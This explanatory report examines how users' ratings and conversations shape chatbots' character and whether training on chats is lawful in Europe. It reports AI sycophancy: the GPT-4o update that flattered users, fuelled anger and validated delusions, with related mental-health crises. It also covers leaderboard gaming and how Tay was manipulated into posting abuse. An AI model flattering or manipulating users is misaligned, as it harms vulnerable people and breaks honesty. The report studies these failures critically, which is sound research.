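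Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and found that the answer depends on the kind of sycophancy. Even the purely pretrained models moved towards a wrong answer when the prompt contained someone's claim that it was right, and they moved further when that person was a professor than when the person was unreliable. But pretrained models mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason, while every version with later training gave in more often.

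This seems to conflict with one of Yang and colleagues' tests, in which pretrained models abandoned correct answers more often than their fine-tuned versions did. But the objections in that test grew more elaborate, with justifications and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues' users simply said they didn't think the answer was right. A model that resists simple disagreement may still give in to a bad argument.

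Neither study tested a company training on hearts or thumbs from its own users, so they don't contradict the results from Meta or the simulations. They show that a developer can't eliminate sycophancy just by leaving users' ratings out of training. Developers are also responsible for how they use ratings, since the people who tapped a heart on Meta AI did not decide that it should train the chatbot's personality or choose the weight of 0.3.

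The source of the ratings also matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic grader to check whether people preferred answers that validated the user. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the comparison site later renamed LMArena, the preferred answer was more validating in 28.4% of comparisons and less validating in 19.8%. Much of this preference was harmless because the user's claim was correct.

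The gap in favour of validating answers, however, was 23.4 percentage points on mistaken claims about morals or relationships. In Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments by annotators in five countries, people slightly favoured the less validating answer to such claims. The datasets differ in their questions, procedures and raters, so the comparison can't show why the results differ.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that personalisation can make a chatbot more sycophantic without further training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. The profiles described invented people, but many chatbots now store similar details about real ones. If the tenant's chatbot stores details of her quarrel with her landlord, it may be more likely to tell her she is right, even if no one has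 trained it on her conversations.

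## How have users shaped the character of released chatbots?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered people too much. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so this is the best-known case of users' approval helping to change a major chatbot. The case is complicated because OpenAI had changed several other things at the same time.

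### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates a model by testing many small changes separately, combining the promising ones, and evaluating the result. During reinforcement learning, it uses several signals to reward answers that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written rules, and liked by users. The April update combined changes to memory, fresher data, and better use of feedback, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Adding this reward was sensible because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong.

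The update did well in most tests before its release. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of people, and they seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, four of whom said users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

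The A/B test was a poor check on flattery because it measured, among other things, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on those ratings whether it has become more useful or only more pleasing. OpenAI's launch tests did not include one for sycophancy, although its written rules discouraged sycophancy.

Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testers were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, staff had identified the fault before the release and the company overruled them. OpenAI admits that it chose the favourable user data over the testers' doubts, and says this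 was "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing a new version of ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version praised users extravagantly, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Users complained immediately. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

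The restored version, from late March, also had this problem. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the one OpenAI had just restored.

### How much did the ratings contribute?

OpenAI has not quantified how much user feedback contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy, and its explanation changed within days. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, OpenAI said that each change in the update may have contributed, and that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably amplified the shift, it said, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.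 According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated the update concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

These accounts agree that ratings contributed to the flattery, but not that ratings were the only cause. The thumbs reward that OpenAI added in April cannot explain flattery in the March version, though that version may have learned from users' ratings in some other way.

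Changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. Suppose the main reward puts a frank answer 0.2 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of two changes moves the balance 0.12 points towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but making both puts the flattering one ahead. To find out how much the ratings mattered in the real update, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them and compare the results. Neither account includes such a comparison.

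OpenAI promised to treat faults of personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, listen more to its hands-on testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Another promise was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This addresses the failure less well than the other changes, because users can stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that flatters them.

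Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized, and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not trace the crises to the thumbs reward, and at least one person had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT before the April update. But the cases show why a chatbot's readiness to agree is a safety concern.

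### Whose preferences do the data represent?

The users in the A/B test liked the update, but the most vocal users hated it. A developer that wants to give users what they want therefore has to ask which users its data represent. That depends on who uses the product, who reacts to its replies, who lets the company train on their chats, and what the company tells its graders to reward.

Companies don't publish the chats they collect, but public collections show that the source of the conversations matters a lot. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared several of these collections, including their own, WildChat, whose contributors had agreed to publication.

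| Collection | Where the text came from | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish | User messages flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Free access to OpenAI's models | 52.9% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | A free site for trying different models | 78.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| ShareGPT | Chats that ChatGPT users chose to share | 92.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
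| Open Assistant | Prompts written by volunteers | 56.0% | 4.1% | 10.3% | 17.6% | 0.5% |

A model trained on ShareGPT would learn almost entirely from conversations in English. WildChat has a better mix of languages, but its users probably knew more about computers than most people, because Zhao and colleagues ran its chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and people shared the link on Reddit. Users didn't need an account, and this anonymity may have attracted people with requests they would not have made under their own names. Most of the flagged messages were sexual. About a quarter of the conversations came from Russia and China, perhaps because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there and people wanted another way to use its models.

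A few heavy users can also supply a disproportionate share of the data. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, examined a later version of WildChat with 2.6 million users, nearly 95% of whom had only one conversation. There were 837 users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and a random sample of 300 of them averaged 418 conversations each. At that rate, the 837, who were 0.03% of users, produced about 7% of all conversations. A developer can limit this by capping how much data it takes from each person, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

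Karnam and colleagues also paid 300 frequent ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries to donate their chat histories. Among them, 61% were men, 63% were under 35, and only four people were 65 or older. These figures describe only the volunteers, but their histories show how quickly use can change. Programming's share of conversations was 52% lower with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, while health's share was 33% higher and role-play's nearly tripled. A model trained mostly on early chats would have learned from many more programming questions and far fewer requests for companionship than one trained on later chats.

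The chatbot's own behaviour affects the data too. The donors followed a suggestion from ChatGPT in about 11% of conversations before GPT-4o and in almost 50% afterwards. These percentages are rough, because Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the suggestions and it matched human judgments only 75% of the time. If a developer treats a longer conversation as a sign of approval, it may be rewarding the model for asking another question.

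### Who clicks, who opts out and who grades

Few users rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Google's internal coding chatbot for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%. These ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least two-thirds of the users rated nothing. Users of Meta AI gave hearts even less often.

A low rate matters only if the people who click have different preferences from everyone else. Suppose 90% of users prefer frank answers and rate one in 200 of the answers they receive, while the other 10% prefer flattery and rate one in 20. For every 1,000 answers, spread evenly among users, the larger group leaves 4.5 ratings and the smaller group leaves five, so a tenth of the users supply more than half of the ratings. These numbers are invented, but a company that only counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cannot tell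 whether its own raters are similarly unrepresentative.

Developers can get feedback from more users by looking for it in their messages. In the Google study, researchers could assess about 67% of conversations from the tone of later messages, compared with 2% from thumbs ratings. But this method introduces a different bias because, as Jin and colleagues note, satisfied users often just end the conversation.

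The people who do speak up also want different things. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Many users found the praise irritating, and some tested the chatbot with bad business ideas to see whether it would object. Others valued its affirmation, particularly people who were isolated or dealing with trauma. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Their evidence shows that some distressed people want affirmation, but not that they are better off with a chatbot that agrees with them. A chatbot trained on the average of both groups' ratings could suit neither.

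Opting out probably distorts the data less than the choice to click does. In Malki and colleagues' British survey, 7.1% of users said they had opted out of training. Even if all of them wanted frank answers and everyone else were evenly divided, the share of all users who wanted frank answers would be 53.5%, compared with 50% in the data. The distortion could be larger on subjects such as health, where people may be more likely to opt out or use a temporary chat. OpenAI also excludes business customers by default, so its data probably underrepresent the work people do through an employer's account. I would treat this as a rough guide, because none of the surveys compares the tastes of people who opt out with those of people who don't.

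Graders can overrule users' preferences. A user may reward a chatbot for calling her idea brilliant, but Project Lily's reviewers have instructions to look for flattery. If a reviewer marks that answer down under OpenAI's standard, the model can learn from the user's own conversation to avoid the flattery she liked.

### Votes on LMArena

Visitors to the comparison site LMArena are more willing to give ratings, since they go there to vote, but they are not typical users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) says that developers are overrepresented among the site's users, which may produce an excess of puzzles and mathematics. It cites a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

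Singh and colleagues tested what a developer could gain from these conversations. They fine-tuned the same small model three times, changing only how much of the training data came from LMArena. They compared each version's answers with those of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o judged which answers were better. The researchers also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

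| Share of training data from LMArena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the model did not improve on the general test. This suggests that training on the data made it better at answering the kind of question LMArena's visitors ask. This may be partly because prompts recur, as 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

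Arena, as the site now calls itself, objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an automatic judge, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much in live votes. The objection is fair because, although ArenaHard's rankings of models closely match the site's, they might not for a model trained on similar prompts. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to this audience's questions, but weak evidence of how far the model would rise in the public ranking.

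The two sides also disagree about who gets the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. Arena says the researchers undercounted open models, which it puts at 40.9% of the total instead of 8.8%. Much of this dispute is about definitions. The researchers report 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 38.6%. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site, so they also have a stake in the outcome.

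Votes can shape a chatbot even if nobody trains on them. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before it launched Llama 4. A developer that tries many versions and releases the one with the most votes is selecting a personality that these voters like. OpenAI similarly chose the GPT-4o update partly because it did well in an A/B test.

Developers can also show voters one personality and release another. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Maverick model reached second place in a ranking based on users' votes in April 2025, but people who tried the public version were unimpressed. Meta had apparently entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

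Testing many versions also inflates the winner's score, since the best of several results is partly luck. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest a large effect, although their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena calculates a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks as new votes arrive. Willison complained that the site's first response had avoided the question of developers publishing only their best result. Arena has since promised that if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in.

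### Tay and deliberate manipulation

Some users give feedback to make a chatbot worse. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenager, on Twitter in March 2016. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that the company built Tay for research on "conversational training". Microsoft told people on Tay's website that the chatbot would get smarter the more they chatted with it. Within a day, Tay was posting Nazi slogans and other abuse. Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

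It is uncertain whether Tay learned racism from its users, though people often cite it as a chatbot that did. PCWorld pointed out that Microsoft didn't explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that it both repeated their phrases and added them to its vocabulary. If it only repeated them, the attackers dictated its racist posts, and its training had little to do with them.

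Most developers now collect conversations first and train later, which gives them time to remove an attack. Cursor, which can retrain its coding assistant within hours, has less time to notice one. Because ratings are rare, a small group could also have a large influence. If users rate 0.6% of a million daily replies, the developer receives 6,000 ratings, which a hundred people could match by each rating 60 replies a day. A cap on ratings per account would make this harder, though attackers could open more accounts.

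### Users' tastes and the company's rules

OpenAI says it starts with the Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave, and uses feedback such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models how to apply them. For example, the company might decide that ChatGPT should be honest, while users' reactions influence how long or warm an honest answer is.

The GPT-4o update shows how this division can fail. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but the model became more sycophantic because the rewards did not enforce that rule strongly enough. Written rules are much better evidence of what a company wants from a chatbot than of what it has trained the chatbot to do.

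A trait can sometimes be traced to its source. For example, the chatbot in Meta's experiment said goodbye repeatedly because of users' heart reactions, although probably neither Meta nor its users wanted it to.

The cause of chatbots' human-like language is harder to identify. In the chat histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, the share of ChatGPT's messages in which it presented itself as a person rose from about 30% to about 60% after mid-2024. The share of users' messages that treated it as a person stayed between 20% and 30%, so ChatGPT was not simply copying its users' language, though they may have rewarded it for sounding human. The measure is very broad, since it counts phrases as ordinary as "I am glad".

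OpenAI more clearly chose the character of its next default model, GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The model validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. By October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let people choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". Users wanted a warmer chatbot, but OpenAI decided how warm to make it, and had a commercial reason to satisfy them.

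A rating is also a poor way to ask people about values. If the tenant from the earlier example gives a thumbs up to a reply that says her landlord is a bully, she may mean only that it comforted her, not that the chatbot should take sides in everyone's quarrels. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit all its users, and said it was exploring more democratic ways to gather their views. Letting users choose a personality avoids part of the problem, because one person's preference for warmth then need not change how the chatbot treats anyone else.

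### What the unpublished data would reveal

Outsiders can't measure users' influence on ChatGPT or its main rivals while the companies keep their training mixtures private. OpenAI has listed the kinds of reward it uses, but not their weights or the number of users behind them. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a few thousand enthusiasts who rate responses have more influence than the millions who don't, or how often graders overrule what users liked.

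A chatbot's behaviour also can't show whether users shaped its character. Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy can appear before any training on preferences, so a chatbot that flatters people may never have learned from its users' ratings.

The influence of ratings may also outlast the model that was trained on them. OpenAI fine-tunes new models partly on good answers written by existing ones. If users' approval made an older model's answers warmer, a new model could learn that warmth by imitating them, even if OpenAI had removed every rating from the new model's training data.

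A company could show how users' ratings affect a model without publishing anyone's chats. It could train the same model with and without the ratings, report how the two versions differ, and say which countries and languages the ratings came from. OpenAI already tests its changes separately before combining them, so it may have some of these results.

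## Is training on users' conversations lawful in Europe?

European law allows a company to train on users' conversations without their consent if it has another legal ground and meets several conditions. It is much less clear whether any particular chatbot meets them. In the best-known case, Italy's against OpenAI, a court annulled a €15 million fine in March 2026 because the regulator no longer had the power to impose it. The court did not consider whether the training was lawful.

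### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers information about anyone who can be identified. This includes most chats stored with an account and many chats with the name removed. Companies outside Europe must follow it when they offer a service, even a free one, to people there.

Four requirements matter most for training:

- The company needs a legal ground for using the data, from a list of six.
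- It must tell people clearly what it does with their data and why.
- It must collect data for specific purposes and not reuse them for incompatible ones.
- If it relies on its legitimate interests, it must let people object. They have to give reasons connected with their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

One of the six grounds is a contract with the user. OpenAI can rely on this ground to process the tenant's request for a letter, because it can't write the letter without reading the request. The ground doesn't extend to training, because she would get the same letter even if OpenAI never trained a later model on her request. That leaves consent and legitimate interests as the realistic grounds for training.

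### When consent is valid

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person has to do something to show agreement, so leaving a setting at its default doesn't count. A company generally can't require consent as a condition of a service that doesn't need the data, and it must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

By this standard, people who clicked past ChatGPT's first screens had not consented to training, because OpenAI had not asked them to accept or refuse it. Even a clear opt-out isn't consent, so companies that train by default rely on legitimate interests instead.

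Even if the company asked for consent, the tenant could give it only for herself, not for her landlord, whose name and debt also appear in the conversation. The company would have to remove his details or find another legal ground for using them. If she later withdrew her consent, the company would have to stop using her conversation. Her withdrawal would not make its earlier training unlawful, and removing what a model has learned is difficult.

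For some conversations, however, a company may have little choice but to ask for consent. The GDPR gives special protection to information about health, religion, political opinions and sex life. A company may not use such data without explicit consent or another exception, and legitimate interests is not an exception. This affects a large share of users, since nearly half of the American ChatGPT users in Tran and colleagues' survey had discussed health or wellness with it. Removing names may not be enough, because colleagues could still recognise someone like the cello teacher with the broken wrist.

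### The three-step test for legitimate interests

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, explained how to apply the test to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish regulator had asked for the opinion because the national regulators had no common position. The opinion guides regulators but does not approve any company's training.

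A company must first identify a legitimate interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. This is the easiest step for a chatbot developer, since the EDPB gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of such an interest.

The second step is to show that using the data is necessary. Training on chats must serve the stated purpose, and nothing less intrusive must be able to achieve it just as well. Developers have some good evidence of necessity, since Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers strongly preferred a model trained on customers' requests to models trained on public collections of language tasks.

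But that evidence supports using some real conversations, not everyone's. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts, while ChatGPT now has more than 900 million weekly users. If one user in 1,000 volunteered, OpenAI would have 900,000 contributors. A regulator could reasonably ask why that would not be enough. OpenAI might answer that volunteers are unlike other users, or that rare failures only show up in a much larger collection. Either could be right, but OpenAI would need evidence for it, because the GDPR makes companies responsible for showing that they comply.

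In the third step, the company weighs its interest against the interests of the people whose data it uses. The EDPB tells regulators to consider how private the information is, how much of it the company uses, whether children are involved, and what harm could follow. Benefits to users count too. A teenager's account of her family's debts would weigh far more heavily against training than a request for a pasta recipe.

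Whether training is lawful depends heavily on what people can reasonably expect. Chatbot users have at least dealt with the company directly, unlike people whose old blog posts ended up in a pretraining collection. But the EDPB warns that a company can't establish reasonable expectations just by describing training in its privacy policy. More than half of the regular chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey did not know their data was used for training. That doesn't settle what they could reasonably have expected, but widespread ignorance makes it harder to argue that everyone should have expected training.

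The EU's highest court was also sceptical of a similar argument in a 2023 case about Meta. It accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this could outweigh the interests of users, especially children, who did not reasonably expect their data to be used on a large scale for this purpose.

A company that would otherwise fail the third step can add safeguards. The EDPB suggests masking personal details, leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, and offering an unconditional opt-out before training begins. These count as extra safeguards only if the law does not already require them.

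OpenAI's training switch helps its case because it goes further than the ordinary right to object, since users don't have to give a reason. But it is a weaker safeguard for the many people who don't know it exists. The suggested delay would also be awkward for companies such as Cursor, which can retrain its model within hours.

In May 2025 a German court, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis for Meta to train on adults' public posts, and refused a consumer group's request to stop it. The ruling was preliminary and is only a partial guide to chats, because people who publish a post expect strangers to read it.

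The argument for legitimate interests is fairly strong when a company trains on ordinary requests from adults, removes their personal details, and tells them prominently how to refuse. It is weak for children's conversations, and legitimate interests alone can't justify using identifiable information about someone's health.

### If a model was trained unlawfully

If a company trains a model on chats without a valid legal ground and then releases it, the EDPB says a regulator could fine the company, restrict its use of the data, or order it to delete the part of the data it used unlawfully. If that isn't possible, the regulator could order the company to delete the whole training set or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, so a regulator would consider the seriousness of the breach, the cost of the remedy, and whether retraining would solve the problem.

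How the law treats a finished model depends on whether it still contains personal data. If someone could extract a person's phone number from it, for example, the GDPR continues to apply, and if the training was unlawful, using the model may be harder to justify. A company that builds a product on another developer's model must check how that developer trained it, and cannot ignore a regulator's finding that the training was unlawful.

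If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not make its use unlawful. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting information about each person in the training data, either directly from the model or by questioning it, is insignificant. A company can support a claim of anonymity by testing the model against known attacks, but the EDPB notes that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

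This approach protects people from leaks, but it could let a company keep much of what it gained by breaking the law. Training on the tenant's complaint might make a chatbot better at writing letters without leaving any trace of who she was. The company could be fined for the training and still sell the improved model. The EDPB notes that national rules may matter too, and cites an Italian law against using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

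### Italy's order and its conditions

The most detailed record of the Italian case is *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024), the decision in which Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI. The case began with a software fault on 20 March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. After reading press reports, the regulator began to look into how OpenAI used personal data more generally.

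On 30 March it issued an emergency order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then made ChatGPT unavailable there. On 11 April the regulator agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. The main ones were to:

- publish a notice explaining how it trained on the data of users and non-users;
- show users a link to the notice before they signed up;
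- stop relying on a contract as its ground for training, and choose consent or legitimate interests;
- give users an easy way to object if it chose legitimate interests;
- let people correct false information about them, or have it erased if correction was impossible;
- introduce age checks;
- run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the regulator.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the conditions due by the end of that month. It had chosen legitimate interests as its legal basis and provided a form for opting out of training. For the information campaign, it arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, notices in two newspapers and a page on its website. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with it, and doubted that the campaign would reach enough people.

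### "Research preview" as a legal defence

OpenAI based its defence partly on its reasons for releasing ChatGPT. It told the Garante that it had launched a free research preview to advance its research, promote responsible use and collect feedback from a diverse group of people. It had not planned a major consumer service. In its view, the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and used it as a service.

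The regulator rejected this argument. The law applies if a company offers a service to people in the EU, whenever they discover it. ChatGPT was free, easy to use and available in Europe from its first day. If the regulator is right, a company must work out its legal ground for using people's data before it releases a chatbot to learn from the public, rather than waiting to see whether the chatbot becomes popular.

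OpenAI began documenting its legitimate interests on 11 January 2023, six weeks after it launched ChatGPT, and finished a first draft on 24 February. Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, found that OpenAI could not show it had identified any legal ground for training before the launch. It did not decide whether legitimate interests could justify the training, and passed that question to its Irish counterpart.

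The regulator also found that OpenAI had not properly informed people. The privacy policy was only in English, and new users had to enter their details before reaching the link to it. OpenAI argued that the policy mentioned improving its services and conducting research, and that a pop-up had warned users that trainers might review their chats. The regulator replied that users would not easily connect "improving services" with training a generative model, and that a pop-up could add to a privacy policy but not make up for what the policy left out.

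OpenAI told the regulator that users could refuse training by contacting support from the first day, or through an online form from February 2023. The three launch screens did not mention that users could refuse. A user who did not know that OpenAI was training on her chats would have had to suspect it, and then write to the company to ask it to stop.

### The €15 million fine

The Garante adopted its decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. The fine had three parts.

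| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| Failing to identify a legal ground in time, inform people properly and check users' ages | €9 million |
| Failing to run the information campaign as ordered | €5.68 million |
| Failing to report the March 2023 data breach to the Italian regulator | €320,000 |

The total was about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2023. Well over a third of it was for the failed campaign, so calling the whole sum a penalty for training on personal data would be misleading. The regulator also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online to explain that OpenAI trained on people's data and how they could object.

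The data breach affected only 440 people in Italy, and OpenAI reported it to the Irish regulator within the 72 hours the law allows. The Italian regulator counted this in OpenAI's favour, but OpenAI did not yet have the Irish base it needed to report there instead of in Italy. OpenAI's move to Ireland later decided the whole case.

### The annulment

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company based in the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main office, even if it has users throughout the EU. A company with no EU base can face a separate investigation in every member country. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante, Italy's regulator, had brought formal charges but not reached a decision.

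OpenAI challenged the fine on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome accepted the first, that the case should have moved to Ireland, and annulled the entire decision, including the order for a new campaign (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It did not examine the other nine, some of which concerned the legal basis for training, OpenAI's privacy policy, and whether the GDPR applied from the day of the launch.

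The dispute was about whether the Garante could still punish breaches that OpenAI had completed before February 2024. The Garante argued that it had to hand over only continuing breaches. Both sides relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which provides for pending cases to move when a company establishes a base in the EU. The EDPB wrote that the issue arose "mainly" with continuing breaches, and the Tribunale di Roma reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only". The court also objected that, under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine the details of a breach to find out which regulator should have examined them.

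This rule is a sensible way to avoid conflicts between regulators, but a company could exploit it by launching a chatbot from outside Europe, waiting for a regulator to investigate, and then opening an office in another country before the regulator reaches a decision. OpenAI's timing is weak evidence that it planned this, because it set up its Irish company six days before Italy's emergency order. Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape* (2026), find the court's reasoning unpersuasive and suggest that the EU's highest court may need to consider the question.

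Moving to Ireland doesn't make a company's earlier conduct lawful. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take over the remaining allegations. Other national authorities had already sent it their files on OpenAI. An Irish decision on whether OpenAI can rely on legitimate interests would matter more to users than the Italian fine did, because training on their chats continues.

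The Garante could also appeal. In March 2026 it said it could not yet assess whether to do so because the court had not published its reasons. In June, after the reasons were available, ADVANT Nctm described the Italian part of the case as closed "for now".

### Proposed changes and the AI Act

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. It would make the legal ground for AI training more certain by stating in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. Companies would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights and offer an unconditional right to object. A separate exception would cover special-category data, such as health information, that remained in a training set despite a company's efforts to keep it out.

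For the tenant, the first change would turn an opt-out that OpenAI offers as a safeguard into a legal right, but it would not turn training off by default. The second change could matter more, because it would relax the rule behind the strongest legal objection to training on chats. The package was still unfinished in June 2026, when ADVANT Nctm wrote that the issues in the OpenAI case would remain important whatever happened to the package.

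The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Under the Commission's template, the developer must state whether it trained the model on users' interactions with that model, and whether it used data from its other products. If it did, it must describe those products in general terms.

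Such a statement would be better evidence of what a company does than its privacy policy. But the template requires much less detail about data from users than about data from the web, for which developers must list the main sites they scraped. A developer doesn't have to disclose how many people's conversations it used, what share of the training data they made up, or how much weight it gave to users' ratings. Publishing a summary also doesn't make the training lawful under the GDPR.

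### Did European enforcement work?

It is easy to argue that enforcement has failed. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023. A representative of one authority told the paper's author that its decision was ready and would appear imminently. By March 2026, none of these authorities had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, and Italy's decision had just been annulled. The threat of large fines has not become much more credible since. The July 2026 fine on Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, was €158,000, about 1% of the annulled fine on OpenAI.

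Without a decision that survives in court, developers don't know how much notice is enough or when they can't rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis. Companies that spend money on complying may also be at a disadvantage to those that launch first and do the legal work later.

The Cross-Border Data Forum also gives the opposite argument that regulators changed companies' behaviour without needing fines. Within weeks of Italy's order, OpenAI had published a fuller notice, made it easier to opt out and introduced age checks. In 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and a better way to object. The regulator also took X to court over its use of public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

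These are real achievements, and they came much faster than the Italian fine. But the Meta and X cases concerned public posts, so they show what regulators can do, not how they have protected chats. OpenAI had begun its legal assessment and put its opt-out form online before Italy intervened, so the author goes too far in claiming that OpenAI and its rivals would have done none of this voluntarily. The order probably sped up changes already under way and made some of them more thorough.

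Europe's rules have so far been better at giving users a choice than at making sure they know about it. OpenAI still trains on personal accounts by default, and in both British surveys most people did not know they could refuse. The Garante ordered a six-month campaign to address this problem, which would have used television and radio to tell people about training instead of a document they were unlikely to open. The court annulled that order along with the fine.

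## What does the law give users in the United States, South Korea and China?

The United States has no general federal law that, like the GDPR, requires a company to have a legal basis before it trains on a conversation. An American who objects usually has to argue that she never agreed to the company's terms, or that the company misled her. South Korea and China have national data protection laws that give consent a larger role, and South Korea's regulator has fined a company that trained a chatbot on private messages.

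### What American users agree to

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users keep whatever ownership rights they have in their prompts, and OpenAI transfers to them any rights it has in the replies. Users also allow the company to use both prompts and replies to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services. In effect this is a free licence with no end date, although users can opt out of training. A separate clause lets OpenAI use ratings and other feedback "without restriction or compensation".

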